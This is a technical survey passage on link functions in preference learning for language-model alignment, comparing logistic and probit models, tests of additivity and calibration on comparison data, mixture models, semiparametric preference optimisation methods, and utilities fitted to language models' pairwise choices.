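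None of these losses controls the KL divergence directly. The second-order term penalises squared margins on responses in the dataset, whereas the gradient of the KL divergence involves squared margins on responses sampled from the current policy. In the summarisation runs, the penalty and the KL divergence rose together near the reference policy but became less correlated as the policy moved away. Even where they were well correlated, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 while the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3. Two links with the same penalty on the dataset can therefore produce policies at different distances from the reference.

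Later theory has extended the GPO family. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) allows graded comparisons as well as wins and losses, and *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues that the loss need not be convex. Tang and colleagues' list already includes a non-convex loss, the Savage loss, which is concave for badly misranked pairs.

Newer training methods have mostly kept the logistic function and changed what goes into it. Raheja and Pochhi describe SimPO, which removes the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length and subtracts a target margin before applying the logistic loss. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops pairs and trains on responses individually labelled "good" or "bad". Most of the eleven methods Kruzhilov compares use a logistic loss, and IPO is one of the few exceptions.

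Researchers have also paid more attention to the source of the data. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that methods trained on a fixed dataset, including DPO and IPO, need data covering every policy they might end up with, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy. Changing the link cannot make up for responses missing from the dataset. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies the properties of the data together with the choice of loss.

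### Direct comparisons of preference models

The most direct test would be to train the same language model once with the logistic loss and once with the probit loss, tune β separately for each, and compare the policies at equal KL. A search found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Kruzhilov's main language-model runs use the logistic loss, and *CUPID in the Model Zoo* uses the probit loss but trains no policy. An experiment with altered links on a Qwen3 model comes closer, and belongs with the methods that learn the link from data.

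Pan and colleagues compared the policies that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models produce, but on route planning. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Their neural network proposes several tours for each map, and the training method compares them in pairs, where the shorter tour always wins. The loss is −log F(αΔ), where Δ is the log-odds of the shorter tour over the longer one and α plays the role of β.

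Preference training worked well overall. On maps of 100 cities, one standard solver's tours averaged 0.15% longer than the optimum after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.07% longer after preference training. Pan and colleagues then compared Bradley-Terry, Thurstone, Plackett-Luce and an exponential function, F(d) = e^d, as preference models on the same problem. The exponential isn't a valid link because it exceeds 1 for positive gaps, but it gives the loss −αΔ, whose gradient with respect to Δ is the same for every pair.

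Pan and colleagues got the best results on the 100-city problem with Bradley-Terry. They found the exponential function more effective on larger or harder problems, and used it for maps of 500 to 10,000 cities and for factory scheduling. They attribute this difference to the logistic and probit gradients, which shrink once the solver strongly favours the better tour. Shrinking gradients may prevent overfitting on small problems but leave the solver stuck with mediocre tours on hard ones.

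The comparison is weak evidence about which link suits human labellers, because the labels contain no noise. When the shorter tour always wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite under both the logistic and probit links, and the models differ only in how quickly the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. The scale of the gaps may also have affected the result. Pan and colleagues advise that each preference model may need its own α, since a value that suits the logistic link makes the probit's gradient shrink too early.

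## Testing the link on comparison data

Three responses are enough to test a link, as long as labellers compare all three pairs. The responses have only two independent reward gaps but three preference probabilities, so the votes can show whether the gaps add up as the chain rule for links requires:

F⁻¹(P(A over C)) = F⁻¹(P(A over B)) + F⁻¹(P(B over C))

A developer can estimate the preferences for A over B and for B over C, use the link to predict the preference for A over C, and compare the prediction with the votes between A and C. When the first two preferences are both 90%, the logistic link predicts 98.8% and the probit link predicts 99.5%.

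Suppose the developer already knows the first two probabilities exactly. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 1,200 votes on A and C to have an 80% chance of rejecting the logistic link when the labellers follow the probit. In 1,200 votes, C should win about 15 times under the logistic link and 6 times under the probit, and the test rejects the logistic link if C wins 8 times or fewer. In practice the developer also has to estimate the first two probabilities, which raises the requirement to roughly 1,600 votes on each of the three pairs.

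The table repeats the calculation for other preference strengths, again with the first two probabilities known.

| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, probit | Votes needed on A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 580,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.900 | 0.911 | 4,200 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 1,200 |
| 0.95 | 0.9972 | 0.9995 | 2,200 |

Moderate preferences are almost useless for testing the link. Beyond 0.9, the two predictions differ by a larger factor, but votes for C become so rare that the test needs more data again.

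Careless answers can invalidate the test even with unlimited votes. If 1.6% of all answers are random clicks, labellers who otherwise follow the probit link will produce the 98.8% that the logistic link predicts. The early RLHF experiments with video clips assumed a rate of random answers six times as high.

Econometricians face the same problem when they choose between logit and probit models for yes-or-no outcomes. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a simulation study in which Chen and Tsurumi tested five statistical criteria for picking the right model. None worked well when the outcomes were split about evenly. When the split was uneven, two worked, but only with at least 1,000 observations. For preference data, the relevant split is the one within each pair, because which response is listed first is arbitrary.

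### What pooling can recover

Most preference datasets have one vote per pair, far fewer than 1,000. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) draws on a public collection of joke comparisons that has five annotators for each pair. On a pair like A and C, all five would agree 94% of the time under the logistic link and 97% under the probit.

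Pooling many pairs can test a link only if the pairs constrain one another. Fang and colleagues count the constraints when every pair of items is compared. There are n(n − 1)/2 preference probabilities for n items, while a model with one score per item has n − 1 free parameters. For 21 items, that is 210 probabilities and 20 parameters. If every response appears in only one comparison, each probability has its own reward gap, so any link can fit perfectly. The same was true of the earlier chain of three comparisons that reversed A and B.

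A reward model computes rewards from shared features, which adds constraints that make it possible to test the link. However, a poor fit could mean that either the link or the features are wrong.

Pooling different triples can also make a correct link look wrong if the developer averages preferences before applying the link. Suppose the labellers follow the logistic link exactly. In half of the triples, A beats B and B beats C with a probability of 85% each, and in the other half with a probability of 95% each. The average for these pairs is 90%, from which the logistic link predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. The true average for A over C is 98.4%, about halfway to the prediction of the heavy-tailed Laplace link.

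The Bradley-Terry model has a property that avoids this averaging problem, which Hamilton and colleagues give as the product rule. When labellers vote on each pair among three responses, the votes can form a cycle in two ways. If A is the best response and C the worst, one cycle contains a single large upset (C beats A) and the other contains two smaller ones (C beats B, and B beats A). Under the logistic link, the two cycles are equally likely for any rewards. A developer can therefore test the link by collecting one vote on each pair in many different triples and counting the cycles of each kind. If probit labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C equally often, they produce the large-upset cycle in 0.42% of triples and the other in 0.99%. About 2,500 triples, or 7,500 votes, would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

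The method needs three responses to each prompt, with separate data to identify the best and worst. It provides evidence about the logistic link from sparse votes, but it cannot recover the preference probability for any particular pair.

### Stern's family of intermediate models

There are other link functions besides the logistic and probit. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) connects the two through a contest in which the first competitor to score r points wins. If each competitor scores at random at a constant rate, the time they need to reach r points has a gamma distribution with shape r.

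With r = 1, the first point decides the contest, and the exponential waiting times give the Bradley-Terry model, as Gumbel noise did in the earlier derivation. As r grows, the gamma distribution approaches a normal one, and the model approaches Thurstone's. Every r gives a valid link, so the same additivity test applies to each.

| Points needed to win | A over C when the neighbouring preferences are 0.90 |
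|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley-Terry) | 0.9878 |
| 2 | 0.9910 |
| 5 | 0.9932 |
| No limit (Thurstone) | 0.9948 |

Distinguishing r = 1 from r = 2 would take about 6,800 votes on A and C, nearly six times as many as distinguishing Bradley-Terry from Thurstone, so an estimate of r from an ordinary dataset would be very imprecise. Stern returned to the question in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), which Hamilton and colleagues cite when they remark that logit and probit fits rarely differ much.

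*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) studies formal equivalence, in which no experiment of a given kind could distinguish two models. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone are equivalent only in a weaker, practical sense, because enough votes would distinguish them. But if one model fits a few hundred votes well, its rivals would fit them well too.

### A test for a whole dataset

The additivity test checks one triple at a time. Makur and Singh developed a five-step test that checks all the pairs together and works for any link that meets some smoothness conditions.

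1. **State the null hypothesis.** There is some set of rewards for which F(r_i − r_j) equals the true preference probability p_ij on every observed pair. The test does not assume particular rewards, only that some exist.
2. **Define a distance from the model.** For the closest possible rewards, square the error in each pair's probability, add up the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of items n. In a complete design this is close to the typical error per pair. Because the closest rewards are awkward to compute, Makur and Singh use the maximum-likelihood rewards instead, and prove that this changes the distance by at most a constant factor.
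3. **Split the votes on each pair into two halves.** The first half is for fitting the rewards.
4. **Estimate the squared distance from the second half.** If item i wins Z of the k′ remaining votes against j, and the fitted probability is q, the pair contributes Z(Z − 1)/(k′(k′ − 1)) + q² − 2qZ/k′ to the statistic T.
5. **Set a threshold by simulation.** Draw random rewards, generate artificial votes from the link, and compute T. After 400 repetitions, the 95th percentile is the threshold, and a larger T on the real data rejects the link.

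The formula in step 4 corrects for sampling noise. If an item wins 15 of 20 votes and the fitted probability is 0.6, the plain squared error is 0.0225. Even a perfect model would show some error, because the win rate in 20 votes rarely equals the true probability. The formula gives 0.0126 here, and the average of its results over many samples is the true squared error for that fitted probability.

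The correction requires at least two votes in the second half, so a pair with fewer than three votes in total contributes nothing to T. On a typical preference dataset with one vote per pair, T would be zero.

For a complete design with n items and k votes per pair, the smallest distance that any test can reliably detect scales as 1/√(nk), so detecting a distance half as large takes four times as many votes. Makur and Singh's simulated thresholds for T are close to 0.75n/k, which allows a rough estimate of the votes needed to distinguish logistic from probit. When matched as closely as possible, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point, so a typical error of half a point is plausible. To detect an error of that size with 20 items, T would need on the order of 1,500 votes for every pair in each presentation order.

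The theory also assumes that all preference probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and the simulated rewards never give a probability above 0.98. Both leave out the nearly unanimous preferences on which the two links differ most.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from LMSYS's chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of two language models. They kept at most 200 votes per pair, dropped pairs with fewer than 30, and started with the five models that had the most votes. For small groups of models, Bradley-Terry and Thurstone both fitted well, and T exceeded the threshold in about 10% of random splits of the data. With 21 models, both links failed, and T exceeded the threshold in around 60% of the splits for Bradley-Terry. Both links likewise fitted NBA basketball results over a few seasons but not over a long period. According to Makur and Singh, this is because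 one score cannot describe a team's strength over many years.

Since the two links fail together, the cause is probably something they share, such as the assumption that each item has a single score. Part of the trend may also arise because larger groups give the test more power. Position bias is another possible cause of the failures. The test treats "A shown first, B second" as a different comparison from the reverse, but every link of the form F(r_A − r_B) predicts the same preference in both. A tendency to favour the first answer would therefore make any such link fit worse. Randomising the order and merging the two counts before the test would remove most of this effect.

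### Checks on a trained reward model

Developers who can't collect thousands of votes per pair can still test a trained reward model on held-out comparisons, usually by checking its calibration. They first rescale the score gaps as in the comparison of losses above. They then group the pairs by the predicted probability that labellers will choose the higher-scored response, and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of votes that went to the higher-scored responses.

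If labellers choose according to a probit model and a logistic model has learned the correct rewards up to scale, the logistic model's predictions are only slightly miscalibrated. When it predicts a 75% chance that labellers will choose the higher-scored response, they choose it 74.1% of the time. For predictions of 90% and 99%, the actual rates are 90.2% and 99.65%. Detecting the error at 99% requires about 1,050 held-out votes on pairs with that prediction. If one pair in twenty is in that group, the held-out set needs about 21,000 pairs.

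Good calibration is weak evidence for the link, because a flexible reward model can adjust its reward gaps until its predictions match the data, as the logistic fit did in the chain that reversed A and B. Errors can also cancel within a group. If the model predicts 90% for every pair in a group, the group looks perfectly calibrated even if the true preference is 99% on half the pairs and 81% on the other half.

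The developer should check the most confident predictions separately, measuring how the share of votes against them changes as the gap widens. Under the logistic link, this share falls from 1.8% at a gap of 4 to 0.03% at a gap of 8. With a 10% lapse rate, it only falls from 6.6% to 5.0%. If the share levels off, that suggests careless answers, and reading a sample of those pairs will often confirm it.

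This check misses errors on moderate preferences. It is also biased, because the pairs with the largest predicted gaps include many whose gaps the model has overestimated, so contrary votes will be more common than predicted even when the link is right. Nor does a contrary vote show whether the labeller made a mistake or holds a different opinion.

Repeated labels help with both problems. If every pair in a group has a true preference of 90%, two independent labellers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In the mixed group of 99% and 81% pairs, they agree 83.6% of the time, so the difference that calibration missed shows up in the second labels. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 3,400 pairs with two labels each.

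Asking the same person to judge a pair again measures how consistent that person's choices are. If people repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, the variation comes from differences between people rather than momentary noise. Memory can inflate this consistency, so some time should pass before the repeat. Repeated labels on isolated pairs cannot test additivity, and they do not reveal errors that all labellers share, such as a common preference for longer answers.

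### Disagreement that looks like a wrong link

Disagreement between labellers can make the logistic link look wrong even when each labeller follows it. Suppose half the labellers have a reward gap of +4 between responses A and B because they value the detail in A, and the other half have a gap of −2 because they find A too long. The first group picks A 98.2% of the time and the second 11.9%. Together they pick A 55.1% of the time, which the logistic link converts to a gap of 0.20. The average gap is actually 1, which would correspond to picking A 73% of the time.

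A gap of 0.20 fits the votes on this one pair exactly, but problems appear on chains of comparisons, even when all the raters agree on the order. Suppose every rater prefers A to B and B to C, but half have gaps of 1 at each step and the other half have gaps of 3. The pooled preference is 84.2% at each step. The logistic link then predicts that 96.6% will prefer A to C, and even the Laplace link predicts 95.0%, but the true figure is 93.9%. A developer might conclude that the noise has very heavy tails, when it is actually logistic and the raters differ only in how strongly they feel.

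If the groups rank the responses differently, there may be no link that fits the pooled votes. For example, three equal groups might rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with little noise. Each group is consistent, but the pooled votes form a cycle in which about two thirds favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A.

More votes from the same pool would only reinforce the wrong conclusion, but knowing who cast each vote would help. The cycle count described above stays valid for mixed raters if one person judges all three pairs in a triple. If every rater follows the logistic link, the two kinds of cycle are equally likely for each rater and therefore in the total. The rater must also judge each pair afresh, because a rater who remembers earlier answers will avoid both kinds of cycle.

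Without rater identities, a developer can fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, in which each vote comes from one of several sets of rewards:

P(A over B) = Σ_h w_h · σ(r_A^h − r_B^h)

where σ is the logistic link, w_h is the share of votes from group h and r^h are that group's rewards. Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse, and whether the votes determine the groups uniquely is a research topic in its own right.

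### One shared ordering or several

Chawla and colleagues used a mixture of this kind to test whether language models' choices come from one ordering or several. Seven open-weight models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models saw every pair many times, in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

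Before fitting any mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ordering could explain the choices under any increasing link. For each triple of items A, B and C, they measured how far the preference for A over C fell short of the stronger of the preferences for A over B and B over C. The random-utility models described earlier rule out such a shortfall. To estimate the shortfall expected by chance, they fitted a non-decreasing curve that predicts each preference from the difference between the two items' average win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

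The observed shortfalls were larger than chance would produce for nearly every model and task. This held when the analysis used only one prompt and one presentation order at a time, which rules out simple position bias. The typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

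The claim to cover any link is slightly too strong, because the simulation uses average win rates in place of rewards. The paper justifies this with an approximation that works best when the rewards are close together. This hardly matters for large shortfalls, but it makes the smallest ones less convincing.

The mixture allowed up to five orderings, each with its own rewards and its own noise term, a lapse rate like the one described earlier. Chawla and colleagues included the noise term because language models often refuse to choose or state that they are picking at random. They measured the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering has all the weight and 2 when two share it equally.

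The effective count ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. It was 1.00 for eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including three of the four tasks for Gemma 4 31B. The highest values may be less reliable, because in tests on synthetic data the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. Four of the fits also failed the paper's convergence checks.

For comparison, the study fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favored saving doctors, executives and other high-status people who were obeying the law. The remaining 15% had no clear interpretation. A single reward function would average the first two components, although they conflict on who should be saved.

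A model can need extra orderings without having more values. City populations have one correct order, yet four of the seven models needed more than two effective orderings on that task. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two components with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the dominant one. The extra orderings on this task reflect persistent confusion about particular cities.

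To check whether the mixture was overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and compared how well three models predicted the choices on them: the plain Bradley-Terry model, the same model with the noise term, and the mixture. The mixture predicted at least as well as both alternatives in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas, and little or no gain on jokes and city populations.

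However, multiple orderings can't explain all the inconsistencies. On half-lives, Gemma 4 31B had an effective count of 1.00 but an excess shortfall of 3.1 percentage points. The paper mentions that correlated noise could also cause cycles, and its model does not separate this from multiple orderings. All three models in the prediction test also use the logistic link, so the mixture could have done better partly because it can fit the shape of the preferences more flexibly. The natural comparison would be a single ordering with a link estimated from the same data, which the study did not include.

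## Learning the link or the noise from the data

A test that rejects the logistic link doesn't show which link to use instead. One solution is to estimate the link from the same comparisons as the rewards, assuming only that it is an increasing function. Another is to keep Gaussian noise but estimate a separate variance for each response. Both approaches make the reward estimates less precise, because the same data must also be used to estimate the link or the noise.

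### An unknown increasing link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, estimates the link while training a language model. Econometricians have fitted choice models with an unknown link since the early 1980s, usually to estimate a few coefficients. Kallus instead aims to learn the policy, and he never fits a separate reward model.

He assumes that labellers prefer A to B with probability F(r_A − r_B), where both F and the rewards are unknown. The target policy π* has the highest expected reward among all policies whose average KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. This is the KL-regularised policy, with λ set so that it uses up the budget. As in DPO, solving for the reward gap gives

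r_A − r_B = λΔ*

where Δ* is π*'s margin for A over B, relative to the reference policy. The probability of preferring A is therefore

P(A over B) = F(λΔ*) = G(Δ*)

where G is another unknown increasing function that absorbs λ. The prompt and the two responses affect the probability only through the single number Δ*, which econometricians call an index. DPO assumes that G is a logistic curve with slope β.

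Training can find Δ* only if the language model can represent π*, an assumption called realisability. Some setting of the network's weights then gives the correct index for every comparison, and only the curve G remains to be estimated. Without realisability, the preferences still depend on one index, but no setting of the weights reproduces it. Kallus's theorems do not cover this case, but he expects his three training methods to produce different approximations.

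### How a third response identifies the policy

An unknown link makes it harder to tell policies apart. Suppose labellers choose the better response 65% of the time when a policy gives it a margin of 1, and 80% of the time when the margin is 2. Another policy with a margin of 3 wherever the first has 2 could fit the votes equally well with a different curve G, but it would behave differently. If both policies stay close to the reference policy, the KL divergence on each prompt is roughly proportional to the squared margin. With one prompt of each kind, the 65% prompt would account for about 20% of the total KL divergence under the first policy and only 10% under the second.

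The votes can rule out the second policy only if some prompts have at least three possible responses. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 65% of the time, B to C 65%, and A to C 80%. Margins add up, so a policy with margins of 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C must have a margin of 2 for A over C. The second policy would need a margin of 3 to match the 80% preference for A over C, so it can't fit all three comparisons.

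The general argument considers a policy with margins Δ that fits the votes as well as the true policy does. There must then be an increasing function m with Δ* = m(Δ) for every comparison. Since both sets of margins add up along a chain of three responses,

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, m(u) = au. The votes therefore determine the margins up to a positive constant, which the KL budget fixes. The votes also don't determine a constant shift in all the rewards for one prompt, but this shift cancels from the margins. As shown earlier, only this scaling and shift of the rewards leave the policy unchanged, so any further freedom in the link would be harmful.

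The proof requires triples of responses with a wide range of margins, and all three pairs in a triple must have some chance of appearing in the data. A dataset with only one labelled pair per prompt can still be enough if the network's shared weights connect similar prompts, but identification then depends on how well the network generalises.

### Fitting the link in steps: PSPO

Profiled SPO (PSPO) looks for the policy and the increasing curve that together make the votes most probable. For a fixed policy, it finds the best curve by isotonic regression. The algorithm sorts the comparisons by index and merges neighbours whenever their outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose five comparisons, sorted by the margin of the second response over the first, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means that the labeller chose the second response. The second and third outcomes are out of order,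 so the algorithm replaces both with their average, giving fitted probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

PSPO then holds this curve fixed, updates the policy several times, and fits the curve again. The curve is a step function, so it is flat within each step and gives the policy no gradient there. It can also assign a probability of 0 to a choice that a labeller later makes, which would make the loss infinite. The implementation therefore interpolates between steps and keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

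Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the right policy as the amount of data grows, if the margins are bounded and the set of possible policies isn't too complex. The proof doesn't give a rate of convergence. The method doesn't require the link to be smooth, but the loss can change abruptly as the policy changes, which makes training difficult.

### Estimating the link from similar comparisons: OSPO

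Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) uses a smoother estimate. To predict the outcome of a comparison with a margin of 1, for example, it averages the outcomes of other comparisons with margins close to 1, giving the closest ones the most weight. It leaves out the comparison's own outcome so that the outcome isn't used to predict itself. This average replaces the logistic probability in the loss.

The name means that, near the right policy, small errors in the estimated link have little effect on the policy, roughly in proportion to their square. If the link is smooth enough, the extra error from estimating it becomes negligible as the data grow. For simple sets of policies, the guaranteed bound on the policy's error then shrinks at about 1/√n for n comparisons, the usual rate when the link is known.

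This guarantee needs stronger assumptions than PSPO's. The link must be smooth and keep rising over the whole range of margins. The triples argument must also hold approximately as well as exactly, so that if some curve nearly turns a candidate's margins into the true ones, a straight line nearly does so too.

OSPO also can't distinguish a policy from its opposite. Reversing the sign of every margin reverses the estimated curve but leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so training may produce a policy that favours the worst responses. The developer can detect this error by checking whether the margins correlate positively with the labels, and correct it by reversing the signs. OSPO also requires the developer to choose how wide a range of margins to average over and to store enough past comparisons for the average.

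### Ranking pairs of comparisons: RSPO

Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link. If the link is increasing, the second response should win more often when its margin is larger. RSPO therefore pairs a comparison that the second response won with one that it lost, and checks whether the margin is larger in the one it won. It looks for the policy that orders the most pairs correctly.

If the link is also symmetric, so that F(−d) = 1 − F(d), swapping the two responses in a comparison doesn't matter. Let Δ_i and Δ_j be the margins of the chosen response over the rejected one in two comparisons. Listing the chosen response second in comparison i and first in comparison j gives margins of Δ_i and −Δ_j, which are in the right order if Δ_i + Δ_j is positive. Simply counting correct orderings gives no useful gradient, so the practical version, pairs-of-pairs DPO (PoP-DPO), uses the loss

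log(1 + e^(−(Δ_i + Δ_j)))

A large correct margin can therefore offset a smaller wrong one. With margins of 4 and −2, this loss is 0.13, while the average DPO loss for the two comparisons is 1.07.

But the logistic function in this loss partly defeats the purpose. Suppose labellers choose the second response with probability p in one comparison and q in another. The logistic ranking loss is lowest when the two margins differ by the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of q, which is also DPO's target. The proof that RSPO works with any increasing link applies to the count of correct orderings, not directly to PoP-DPO. Kallus cites results that connect this count to PoP-DPO, but they give only a weak guarantee in the worst case.

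Ranking can also require far more data. In one example with a complex set of policies, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and about 4,000 times as many for RSPO. These guarantees are upper bounds on the error, so the practical difference may be much smaller.

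### Two experiments with simulated labels

Kallus first tested the methods on an artificial problem with 10 possible actions. A randomly generated neural network defined the rewards, and the policies had the same architecture, so realisability held. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each link. The links were mixtures of two shifted logistic curves,

F(d) = ½σ(4(d − s)) + ½σ(4(d + s))

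where σ is the logistic function and s ranges from 0 to 1.5. At s = 0 the link is logistic. The table shows how much the largest shift changes it.

| Reward gap | Probability when s = 0 | Probability when s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |

At the largest shift, labellers are almost indifferent to gaps below 1 but have strong preferences at gaps of 2. The logistic link converts the probabilities for gaps of 1 and 2 into inferred gaps of 0.24 and 2.76, so the larger gap appears to be 11.5 times the smaller one when it is actually twice as large.

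All the methods did well under the logistic link (s = 0). As s increased, DPO's average reward at a fixed KL divergence fell. PoP-DPO held up under small shifts but got worse at larger ones, as its logistic loss would suggest. PSPO's results were mediocre but nearly constant, and OSPO had the highest reward at every value of s. DPO already had the right link at s = 0, so part of OSPO's advantage must come from something else, such as easier optimisation.

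The experiment shows that learning the link can help when the logistic shape is badly wrong, but not whether it is worth the effort when the true link differs from the logistic as little as the probit does. The shifted links are more extreme than any link in the standard random-utility family. Their noise, like the uniform noise behind IPO, can't be the difference between two independent errors with the same distribution.

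In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-0.6B generated two responses to each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and an existing reward model scored them. Kallus rescaled the score gaps to a standard deviation of 1 and simulated the labels with the same kind of shifted link, but without the factor of 4, so a given shift distorts the link less. He then trained policies with each method and compared their scores at the same KL divergence.

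The methods performed similarly under the logistic link, but DPO fell behind as the shift increased. PSPO and OSPO gave noisier results than in the artificial problem. PoP-DPO was the most stable of the three new methods. Kallus attributes this stability to its familiar loss and its use of information from pairs of comparisons.

He ran only four replications and says the results should be read qualitatively. Training was also very short. A run of 100 steps with four comparisons each used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons for policy updates. PSPO refitted its link only every 50 steps, so it could rarely alternate between fitting the link and updating the policy. Since the labels came from a reward model and a chosen link, the experiment can show how the methods perform under a known error in the link, but not whether human labellers produce such an error.

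Both PSPO and OSPO needed extra stabilisation on the language model, including mixing 5% of the logistic link into the estimated one. Kallus also sketches a simpler method that trains an initial policy, estimates the link once, and continues training with that link fixed. The last stage would be as simple as DPO, but he has not worked out its guarantees.

### Separate noise for each response

Even an unrestricted link assumes that the noise difference has the same distribution in every comparison. If labellers agree about a plain answer but disagree widely about a joke, equal reward gaps can produce very different preference probabilities. Case III of Thurstone's law allows for this. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation σ_A and σ_B,

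P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean rewards. The response with the higher mean still wins most of its comparisons with the other.

Suppose the rewards of responses A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 4, 0.5 and 0.5. Labellers prefer A to B 59.8% of the time and A to C 69.0% of the time, but B to C 92.1% of the time. The table shows each response's expected number of wins if it meets each of the other two once, and its reward from a Bradley-Terry fit in which every pair appears equally often.

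| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Expected wins | Bradley-Terry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 |

A has the highest mean and wins a majority against both B and C, yet the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above it. This reversal appears once A's standard deviation exceeds about 3.6. The fit matches each item's expected wins, and B gains more from its reliable wins over C than it loses to A. A balanced design guarantees the right order only when one link applies to every pair.

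A probit link with equal variances still puts B above A. No other increasing link can fit these preferences either, because the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C, but the preference probability is much lower for A and B. In a model with a single link, A should beat C at least as often as B does.

Chawla and colleagues also found such shortfalls and explained them with several latent orderings. Unequal noise could also explain some of them, but not majority cycles, because under independent Gaussian noise the majority always favours the response with the higher mean. Noise that is correlated between responses raises further problems, which matter most when some responses are near-copies of others.

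### Why separate variances need more data

If each response has its own variance, a model of n responses has n means and n standard deviations. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, which leaves 2n − 2 free parameters. Three responses give four free parameters but only three preference probabilities, and four responses give six of each. Five responses give eight parameters and ten probabilities, so five is the smallest number of responses for which we can use the votes to test the model.

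On a typical preference dataset, where each response appears in one comparison, maximum likelihood gives misleading variances. Reducing the noise makes the observed choice more probable if the chosen response has the higher mean, while increasing the noise raises the probability toward 50% if it has the lower mean. A flexible model can therefore assign a probability near 100% to every label it predicts correctly and near 50% to every other label. Sharing the variance estimates across similar responses limits this problem, but the estimates then depend on the features that define similarity.

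The variances also affect how strongly each comparison changes the means. When the means are equal, the size of the log-likelihood gradient for each mean is 0.798 divided by the standard deviation of the noise difference. In the example, this is 0.20 for A against B and 1.13 for B against C. If the model wrongly assigns a response a high variance, comparisons involving that response will have little effect on its mean.

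### Fitting utilities to language models' choices

It's easier to collect enough choices from a language model than from people, because a model can answer the same question many times. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone models with separate variances to the choices of 23 language models. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the options in both orders and, for most experiments, repeated each prompt ten times.

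Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so ten answers for every pair would require more than 1.2 million answers per model. To reduce the number of queries, they first queried a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often. They then repeatedly fitted the Thurstone model and queried new pairs with similar fitted means and few previous comparisons. This gave higher accuracy than random selection with the same number of queries.

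However, pairs with similar means provide little information about the variances. When two means are equal, the predicted preference is 50% whatever the variances are. A procedure for estimating variances would also need pairs with clearly different means.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models, and estimated that the probability of a preference cycle was below 1% for the largest ones. But neither result shows that separate variances are necessary. A prediction counts as accurate if the predicted probability is on the correct side of 50%, which depends on the order of the means, so the variances affect accuracy only through their influence on the fitted means. And a low rate of cycles doesn't imply a single link, since the three responses in the table above form no majority cycle.

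The fitted noise also includes systematic behaviour. When the models had no strong preference, GPT-4o often favoured the option labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". If a model always picks "A", averaging over both orders of the options gives a preference of exactly 50%, even though none of its answers is random. That 50% is a reasonable measure of indifference, but the fitted standard deviations shouldn't be read as randomness in the model's judgement.

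Other results in the paper depend on the spacing of the utilities. One test compares a lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. Suppose a lottery gives the best outcome with probability 0.8 and the worst otherwise. If the expected-utility rule holds, the utility gap between the lottery and the worst outcome should be four times the gap between the best outcome and the lottery. If the model prefers the best outcome to the lottery 70% of the time, it should then prefer the lottery to the worst outcome 98.2% of the time under an equal-variance probit and 96.7% under the logistic link. The choice of noise model can therefore affect whether the same choices seem to follow the rule when some preferences are nearly certain.

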